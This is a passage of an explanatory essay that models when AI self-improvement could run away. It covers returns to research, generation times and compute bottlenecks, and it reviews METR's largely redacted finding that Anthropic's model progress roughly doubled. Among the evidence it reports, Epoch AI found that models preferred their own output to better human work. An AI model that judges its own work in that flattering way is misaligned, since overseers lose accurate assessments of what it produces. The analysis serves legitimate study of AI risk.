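That conclusion rests on one company's deals. Guarantees like Broadcom's could also weaken when lenders most need them, since a slump in demand for chips would hurt both the guarantor and the borrower. The interest rates and guarantees that lenders demand for the next data centres would be good evidence of whether finance is tightening. Tighter finance would not directly affect the scaling law, because a run with the same text, method and compute reaches the same loss whatever the cost of borrowing.

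### If growth in compute halves

Less money or fewer chips would change how soon companies reach a given level of compute. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, the time needed for a hundredfold increase is:

t = ln 100 / ln g

"Growth halves" can mean that the yearly growth factor halves, say from 5 to 2.5, or that compute takes twice as long to double. The table shows both cases.

| Growth now | Time to 100× now | If the yearly factor halves | If the doubling time doubles |
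|---|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 6.6 years |
| 5× a year | 2.9 years | 5.0 years | 5.7 years |

The next hundredfold increase would therefore take about two to three and a half years longer. Chip sales are also growing 2.5-fold a year, so this slowdown is roughly what would happen if leading laboratories could no longer increase their share of the world's chips.

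## What a self-improvement loop needs in order to run away

If growth in computing power slows, AI progress can run away only if AI improves its own software fast enough to compensate. In 2013, Yudkowsky compared this loop to a nuclear reactor, but he had no figures for AI. Economists have since expressed the comparison in equations, and in 2026 several of them added rough numbers.

### The growth equation

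Let A stand for an AI system's ability, or for how efficiently it turns computing power into useful work. The simplest model of the feedback loop is:

rate of change of A = k × A^r

Here k sets the overall pace, and r, the returns parameter, sets how strongly current ability speeds up further improvement. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed at which A rises, so A grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed interest rate. If r is below 1, A keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with A, and A has a singularity.

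Starting from A = 1, with k = 1 per year, the solution for any r other than 1 is:

A(t) = [1 + (1 − r)t]^(1/(1 − r))

The table shows how far A has multiplied in three cases.

| Time | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 3 years | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 years | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 years | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year, the three paths are so close that they would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. When r is 1.2, nearly all the growth comes at the end. One year before A becomes infinite, it is still only about 3,000.

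Human population growth is a rough precedent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that over the last million years the population's percentage growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to an r of about 2. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s and has fallen since, so a curve with a singularity can fit a long stretch of history and then stop fitting.

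### Duplicated work and harder ideas

Economists usually derive r from a 1995 model by Charles Jones, which describes how research improves technology:

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ sets how much extra researchers help. It is normally below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and take time to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast.
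- β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve by about a quarter.

With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero makes percentage growth fade. AI changes this because better software also supplies more research labour. If C is the computing power available for research and A is the efficiency of the AI, then L = C × A, since AI that is twice as efficient does twice as much work on the same chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

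rate of change of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

So r = 1 + λ − β, and the loop runs away if λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 1.2. With the two values swapped, it is 0.8. The derivation holds compute fixed, which isolates the effect of better software but leaves out any new chips a company buys.

A self-improvement loop can run away even if ideas get harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al.) reports that doubling chip density every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over those roughly four decades, density doubled about 20 times and research effort only about four times. In Jones's model, growth is steady when added research effort exactly offsets the harder ideas, and the growth rate of technology divided by that of research effort then equals λ/β. For chips, this ratio is about 5, well above the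 1 that a runaway loop needs.

Chip progress did not run away, because people did the research and denser chips did not create more engineers. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined AIs doing the research and running on the chips they improved, so each doubling of speed would take half as long as the one before. He ignored the rising difficulty of the research and the time it takes to build a chip factory.

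### Faster than exponential without a singularity

Nothing guarantees that real progress follows a power of A. Ord therefore replaces A^r with any function f(A). Raising A by a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the total time to reach infinity is:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting value of A to infinity

If this integral is finite, A has a singularity at that date. For A^1.2, starting from 1, the integral is exactly five years, as in the table. For A × log A, the integral is infinite, so there is no singularity, even though A grows faster than any exponential. In this second case, starting from 10 with k = 1 per year, A would be above 500 after one year, about 24 million after two, and about 10²⁰ after three.

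Ord suggests how this could happen. If there are A AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another, progress would be proportional to A × log A. When improvement is modeled as continuous, this is a narrow case between exponential growth and a singularity. It becomes much more important when each round of improvement takes time.

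### How short a round can become

A company has to design, train and test a model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time has a minimum above zero, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite gain, so there is no singularity, however large the gains are.

If each round takes a year and squares A, then A goes from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. The time A takes to double falls from about 0.30 years in the first round to 0.15 in the second and 0.075 in the third. This doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero, but A is finite at every date. Falling doubling times are therefore poor evidence that a singularity is coming.

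Ord proves that a singularity requires infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time and A to grow without limit over those rounds. Faster growth in A cannot make up for rounds that shrink too slowly. If round n takes 1/n years, there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. But a singularity does occur if round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, even if each round adds only 1/n to A.

Recent training runs have instead become longer, by a factor of about 1.4 each year. Companies have mostly used better methods to train better models rather than to finish sooner. On the same chips, they could in principle use a hundredfold gain in efficiency to cut a 100-day run to one day, but the resulting model would be no more capable than the one from the longer run. To get a better model from each round, a company can't use the whole gain to shorten training.

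Part of a training run also has to happen in sequence, because each adjustment to the parameters starts from the result of the last one. If a run needed 500,000 adjustments and each took at least half a second, it would last almost three days even with unlimited chips. Testing and later training would add to that.

Some loops are much shorter. In seconds, an AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly, because the model inside stays the same. At the other extreme, developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also concludes that the length of the development cycle becomes a limit once research is fast enough.

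If the time per generation cannot fall below some minimum and each generation improves A by a similar percentage, Ord expects exponential growth at human speed, then a period of acceleration as AI shortens the generations, then a faster exponential at machine speed, and finally a plateau. This makes a true singularity unlikely, but a tenfold speed-up would still produce a decade's worth of progress each year.

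### How strong the loop is now

The most detailed public estimate comes from two researchers at METR and seven other economists. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply three quantities:

- The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency rises in the long run for each 1% increase in research effort. In Jones's model it equals λ/β. They set it to 1, because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year.
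- The response of ability to efficiency is about 15 points on the ECI for each tenfold gain, or 6.5 points for each increase by a factor of 2.72. They take it from the relation between ECI scores and training compute, assuming that better algorithms help as much as more chips.
- The response of research to ability is the percentage by which research effort rises with each ECI point. This is the hardest to measure.

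The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. With the first two values, that requires each ECI point to raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would need to have made the company's research about 15% more productive.

The evidence suggests a smaller effect. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which puts the loop at a little under 60% of the strength it needs to run away.

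Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also point out that research requires more than labour, and cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per ECI point, and the loop would have to be about five times stronger to run away. With a twofold gain instead of a fourfold one, it would have to be about 11 times stronger. Twofold is the top of the range in METR's own survey of technical workers.

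These results are close to Naam's estimate, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam credits the model behind his chart to an Elasticity Institute paper, apparently the one by Cunningham and colleagues, who all belong to the institute. His figure is therefore probably a more pessimistic reading of the same model rather than independent confirmation.

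Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the third quantity from spending. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, it equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI workers, multiplied by a number for how much a smarter worker is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Older studies put that number at 0.15 to 0.3, so the third quantity would reach the 15% threshold only if running AI workers took up at least half of all research spending. No company publishes that share, though OpenAI said in July that the part of its research compute used for coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

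A loop too weak to run away can still speed up progress. In a loop of strength s, each gain brings a further gain s times as large, so when s is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − s) times the initial gain. A loop with a strength just under 60% more than doubles the growth from other sources, such as hiring, and one at 20% adds a quarter. A doubling in speed, such as the one METR estimated for Anthropic, therefore does not require a self-sustaining loop.

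Two of the paper's authors, in a note on METR's website, call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The loop is also probably getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over 16 points may understate how much the latest point helped.

### The data behind β

Nobody can observe β directly, so researchers usually infer λ/β by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Uncertainty about either growth rate makes the estimate of λ/β uncertain too. The table uses estimates of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues collected, with the same assumption in each case that research effort triples every year.

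| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5× | 0.37 | 42% |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5× | 0.83 | 18% |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3× | 1.00 | 15% |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5× | 1.14 | 13% |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10× | 2.10 | 7% |

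With the highest estimate, the observed 9% would be enough for the loop to sustain itself, but the 3% that allows for labour's limited share would not. That estimate may be misleading here, because research effort may also have more than tripled in the period it covers. Dividing fast recent progress by the slower growth of earlier effort would make the return look too high.

The estimated return also depends on how research effort is measured. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the number of human researchers and finds that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which favours an explosion. But those researchers also had more chips each year. For example, if efficiency triples while headcount doubles, the return measured by headcount is about 1.6. If total effort, including compute for experiments, also triples, the return is 1.0.

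Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own economic model of the loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find (β is above zero, in Jones's terms), which makes an explosion less likely. But β can be above zero while λ/β is well above 1, as the chip industry shows, so their conclusion weighs against a runaway loop only to the extent that β is large compared with λ.

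### What A measures

In the derivation of r, A is efficiency, so doubling it is equivalent to doubling the number of AI researchers without changing their quality. Ord points out that this describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI could also make itself smarter, and a company would presumably choose the best mix of more researchers and smarter ones.

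In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI argues that a runaway loop needs fast enough improvement in both capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of compute on those tasks. Neither can substitute for the other. If efficiency were all that mattered, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible. More efficient AI researchers are of limited use if people still have to do a tenth of the work, and an AI that can do every task still needs to become more efficient if compute is fixed.

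Tadepalli estimated both from recent data. Capability is probably improving fast enough, but efficiency is borderline. When he repeatedly drew the uncertain inputs at random, 49% of the draws led to an explosion. This result is much more favourable than Naam's, but the two conflict less than they seem to, because Naam asks how strong the loop is now, with people still doing much of the work, while Tadepalli asks whether recent rates of improvement would be enough to sustain the loop with compute and human labour held fixed. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's result, so measuring that rate better could change the 49% substantially.

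### Compute as a limit on experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a larger workforce doesn't supply them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists this among the main things that could slow the loop. How much it matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. A common formula, here with equal weight on both, is:

research effort = [½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ)

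Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 100 while compute stays the same. Research effort rises about 30-fold if the elasticity is 2, and tenfold if it is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, research effort less than doubles, however much labour is added.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They fitted two versions of the formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In a later paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Data from before 2025 could hardly settle the question anyway, because no company then had close to 100 times as much research labour per chip as its rivals.

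Even the middle case, an elasticity of 1, can stop a loop from running away. With equal weights, doubling AI labour has half its former effect on a logarithmic scale, so r becomes 1 + λ/2 − β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r falls from 1.2 to 0.9.

Better algorithms could offset some of the loss by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If a new method trains a test model with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many tests. This works well when results from small models predict results from large ones. If researchers have to test ideas at close to full size, and full size keeps growing, the larger tests use up the savings.

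Final training runs create a similar problem. The usual assumption is that ability depends on algorithmic efficiency (A) multiplied by training compute (T). Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative, min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only as far as there is enough compute to exploit them. If A and T had always grown in step, the two formulas would fit the past equally well. But if T then stopped growing, further improvements in A would add nothing under the second formula. The evidence that many past efficiency gains depended on scale makes something between the two formulas plausible, in which case a loop that relies on software alone would be weaker than A × T implies.

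### Naam's axes

One objection to Naam's broader case for diminishing returns is that his curves use the wrong axes. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he calls returns logarithmic when multiplying an input, such as compute, by a fixed factor adds a fixed number of points to a score. But a score is only one measure of ability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ten times the effective compute adds about 15 ECI points. Epoch AI's rule of thumb, which Naam also uses, is that every five points double the length of the software tasks a model can complete. Ten times the effective compute therefore lets a model complete tasks about eight times as long, so returns that are logarithmic in ECI points are almost proportional in task length.

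Ord gives a similar example from chess. Programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, so the shape of a curve on one scale cannot show whether a loop will run away.

Plotting a different measure can also exaggerate progress. If a system goes from 99% to 99.9% reliability, it completes ten times as many tasks between failures. At 100%, that number becomes infinite, even though the system has only stopped making mistakes on one kind of task. Ord warns that the length of tasks a model can complete could similarly become infinite while the model still lacked creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

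The loop's strength depends on how much faster research goes when ability rises. The product that Cunningham and colleagues calculate is the same whatever scale the index uses. Doubling the number of points on the index would double the points added by each gain in efficiency, but halve how much each point helps research. The objection therefore holds against reading diminishing returns off a chart of scores, including Naam's charts of parallel agents. It has little force against his estimate that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, provided he used that product to calculate it.

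### Temporary spurts and wider loops

A loop that passes the threshold can fall below it again. Suppose the cost of training has two equal parts, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that part free, total efficiency would only double, and any further gains would have to come from the other part. Some improvements also have a limit. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already reaches half its maximum speed, AI can at most double that speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at some parts of model training than others, so they think spurts of growth are likely.

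Research fields that could not run away alone can do so when they improve one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition for this in a network of fields. For example, suppose software improves at a rate of (software)^0.6 × (chips)^0.5, and chips improve at a rate of (chips)^0.6 × (software)^0.5. If either stood still, growth in the other would fade, because 0.6 is below 1. If they rise together, each has an r of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, and both run away. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that when companies share their improvements, the industry can run away even if no single company could.

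Davidson and colleagues add a loop through the economy, in which more able AI raises output and the extra output funds more research. Adding this loop drops the assumption that compute is fixed and makes a runaway path easier to reach. The loop is much slower than one through software, which is partly why Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their main calculation.

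## Whether AI progress is already speeding up

The most detailed public evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the difference. The estimate covers tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

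### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews with employees. According to the summary quoted by Mowshowitz, they also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of progress in pretraining and RL, training compute in many areas, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and forecasts for a future model. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic refused a few requests for data.

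METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague checked that person's work.

Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may be a good reason, but readers still have to take much of the conclusion on trust. METR's staff did not all agree on the conclusion,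 and both they and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to fit the redacted evidence together.

The conclusion is somewhat more credible because METR's team had not expected it. They had thought that diminishing returns and the dependence on compute would make a marked acceleration unlikely. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had also predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

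### How a change of slope is estimated

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. The method behind the original index, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty. Software then searches for the values that best match all the known results, using this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

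- C is the model's ability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
- s sets how sharply scores rise as ability passes that difficulty.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and s is 0.1. Models with abilities of 140, 150, 160 and 170 would score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Each 10-point gain in ability adds less to the score as it approaches 100%. An old model and a new one can be placed on the same scale without taking the same test, as long as other models' results link their tests.

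METR dated each Anthropic model by when most of the company's employees could use it, and compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. The simplest way to do this is to fit a line with one bend and divide the slope after the bend by the slope before it. METR's main estimate of this ratio was 1.9, which means that scores rose about twice as fast after October 2025 as before.

According to the LessWrong user dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026), the later line rises by about 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier one rose by about 15. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that every five points correspond to a doubling in the length of the software tasks that models can complete. By that rule, the doubling time fell from about four months to about two.

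The 95% confidence interval for the speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Placing the hardest tasks further apart on the scale spreads out the newest models, which makes recent progress look faster. Different assumptions gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

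When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, an ordinary pace afterwards would also look like an acceleration. The index may overstate progress on work that is harder to judge, because a computer can mark most of its tasks. But METR also saw evidence that growth in the AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

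### Trends at other companies

The public version of the index supports a speed-up at Anthropic, but not necessarily one caused by AI. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the record score across all companies also began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. OpenAI's models accounted for that change, and Anthropic's showed no similar change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and the two changes did not combine to make the industry's record rise four times as fast. Coding agents were too weak to explain the 2024 change, so Anthropic's might be the benefit of large-scale RL arriving a year later.

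This is the best alternative explanation for the slope because it accounts for both companies with one cause. Public evidence can't rule it out. RL compute can grow very quickly without making total training compute grow faster, as long as it starts from a small enough share. METR saw training compute for each area, which may have included the figures needed to test this explanation, but those figures aren't public.

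In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with the leaders. Catching up explains less once a company is in front. Anthropic's best public model now leads Epoch AI's hand-graded test of real work and roughly ties with OpenAI's best on Epoch's benchmark index. The unreleased models that METR added also made the trend steeper.

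Before 2024, the length of software tasks that models can complete grew about threefold a year, and growth then sped up to about tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of compute. METR's later work on public models does not describe a slowdown. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report rapid gains in the abilities that matter for AI research, and say that these are becoming harder to measure.

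An industry total can also accelerate when no company does. In the May 2026 essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and the total sped up largely because Anthropic had come to make up a larger share of it. Capability records can mislead similarly when the lead passes from one company to another.

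### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that the figure was very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers did not agree on AI's share.

In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try many more. Employees told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though they saw early signs that this could change soon. But another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Dprkay counts two mentions of hiring among the 11 researchers METR quotes, and guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities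 grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year.

Growth in research compute is the other main possible explanation for the acceleration. According to Hyperdimensional, critics of the report noted that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' abilities. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, which leaves open how much AI contributed. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Ball noted that it did not rule out faster growth in research compute.

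Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, tried to estimate the effect of research compute with a formula proposed by Greenblatt:

software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI doubles the work that researchers get done, experiments become the bottleneck, so a sensible company would also double its research compute. Progress would then be twice as fast, with labour accounting for 55% of the gain and compute for 45% on a logarithmic scale. Dividing METR's 80% in these proportions attributes 44% of the total acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute.

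The calculation shows how easily an estimate can credit AI with the effect of extra chips, but its inputs are not measurements from Anthropic. Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from the company's incentives. If chips were scarce or had to be diverted from serving customers, Anthropic might have added fewer, and AI's share of the gain would be higher. The effects of AI and extra chips are also hard to separate in principle. If Anthropic bought chips because AI had made experiments quick to write, neither would have produced the same gain alone. Ord's division between RL and longer reasoning has the same problem.

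### What the compute finding means for larger runs

METR's finding concerns a change in the growth rate of training compute. Compute can still contribute a great deal while growing at the same rate as before, so the finding is not evidence that larger runs have stopped producing better models.

As a rough illustration, suppose that Anthropic's training compute grew fivefold a year both before and after October 2025, like that of the leading models in general, and that each tenfold increase adds about 15 ECI points, the figure Cunningham and colleagues use. Larger runs would then add about 10 points a year in both periods.

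| | Points a year before October 2025 | Points a year after |
|---|---|---|
| From more training compute | about 10 | about 10 |
| From everything else | about 5 | about 19 |
| Total | about 15 | about 29 |

Larger runs would still supply about a third of the gain. For the total to double, everything else (better algorithms, better data and more efficient use of the same compute) would have to improve almost four times as fast. If compute added only five points a year, everything else would have to improve about 2.3 times as fast. Anthropic's real figures are not public, and a point on the AECI may not equal a point on the ECI, so the table cannot show the return on Anthropic's runs.

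Anthropic also might not have been able to produce the same models with smaller runs, because research on algorithmic progress suggests that some better methods give their full benefit only at large scale. To measure the return on size, Anthropic would have to train models of different sizes with the same method and compare them.

### Reports from Anthropic and its staff

Some of the most dramatic figures are the least reliable. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier was about half that, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Employees put little effort into their votes, which they cast as emoji reactions, and METR treated the results as very weak evidence.

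Such estimates warrant caution. In a 2025 METR trial described in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. Afterwards they believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. The tools are far better now, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but people's ability to judge their own speed may not have improved.

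Making labour 12 times as productive would raise total research effort only about 2.3-fold if labour counts for a third of that effort, as in one of the calculations by Cunningham and colleagues, and everything else stays the same. An accurate answer of 12 in the poll would therefore not mean that models improve 12 times as fast, and the poll and METR's estimate differ less than they appear to.

Records of finished work avoid some of these problems. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the increase still implies researchers became more than twice as productive, if the code is as good and concise as before. That is a large assumption about code written mostly by AI, and some of Kwa's colleagues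 disagree with the conclusion. In METR's survey of technical workers, the typical reported gain was about threefold in speed but at most twofold in the value of the work.

Anthropic's official statements have moved towards METR's conclusion. In its August risk report, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It had also become less confident in that assessment because its models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests, Benzinga (2026) reports. In the private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup just below twofold, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR said that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research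 group says* (2026).

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Shortly before METR's report came out, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently" meet this definition. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Data this noisy can't distinguish a factor of 1.9 from a factor of 2, so a rule that depends on the difference leaves the company a lot of discretion.

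### Research tasks at OpenAI, Google and Epoch AI

OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, which Naam used in his September essay, show much less progress than the benchmark indices. In November, OpenAI released a longer series with a revised method, and Google has released similar figures for a single period. Naam now calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for impossible or ambiguous requests and for faulty tools. Estimates based on the ECI are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

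Different ways of measuring task length could explain much of this gap. METR's benchmark uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Dividing the benchmark estimates by ten would still leave them about three times too long for OpenAI and four times too long for Google.

The trend in OpenAI's task length is harder to dismiss. Naam finds that task length grew far more slowly from June to October than either the AI 2027 scenario or extrapolations from benchmarks implied. If models were getting much better at research as a whole, longer tasks should have become feasible. Researchers may have been choosing harder tasks, though, and these are OpenAI's figures, so they aren't direct evidence of what happened at Anthropic. By contrast, Anthropic's own figures show success on its hardest and least clearly specified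 coding tasks rising by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May, according to Tom's Hardware. But coding and research are different work, and no company has published both measures using the same definitions.

Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work and published the results on 17 November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

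These results measure the models at one moment, and a model can fall short of a professional standard while improving very fast. The results are more useful as a check on the indices. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index, but when staff graded the models' work by hand, Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82%. An index that misses a 17-point difference between two current models could also miss part of the change between last year's models and this year's. Here the index underrated Fable, which fits METR's suggestion that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks.

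### One change of pace or continuing acceleration

Suppose the AECI had been rising by 15 points a year and then rose by 29 in the year after October 2025. At least three paths could produce that result. A single unusually good model could have lifted the scores by an extra 14 points, after which progress returned to its old pace. The pace could have risen once and stayed at 29 points a year. Or the pace could keep rising, as it would if each generation of AI sped up the work on the next.

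| Points gained since October 2025 | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pace throughout | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| One-time jump | 29 | 44 | 59 |
| One lasting rise in pace | 29 | 58 | 87 |
| Pace rises 1.9-fold every year | 29 | 84 | 189 |

Three of the paths reach the same level after one year, and METR had about one year of data. Only the timing of the gains within that year can help tell them apart.

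Anthropic's released models are consistent with a one-time jump, in which Claude Mythos Preview was well above the earlier trend but progress before and after it kept its usual pace. Three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, make this less likely because they continued the steep rise. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes new unreleased models.

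Progress may have both jumped and sped up. When dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, the line after the jump was still 1.63 times as steep as the line before it. Starting the new trend ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the model, raised the ratio to 1.69. These fits rely on a few points with wide margins of error, but they suggest that one exceptional model does not explain all of the apparent speedup.

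Evidence that the pace is still rising is much weaker. METR saw signs that some growth rates had increased again recently, but most of the details are secret. Dprkay suspects that the speed-up was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and has only recently approached 2. Published estimates have also risen, from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 and then 1.9 within about six weeks. The rising estimates might reflect continuing acceleration, but a single change of pace could also produce them, because each new model on the steeper trend line makes the change easier to detect.

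METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It therefore saw a significant risk that better models would speed up research further. It was not confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Even without a bottleneck, acceleration might not continue. OpenAI kept up its faster pace after 2024 but did not speed up again, as far as nostalgebraist can tell from the public index, and Anthropic could follow the same pattern.

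## Measurements that would tell the views apart

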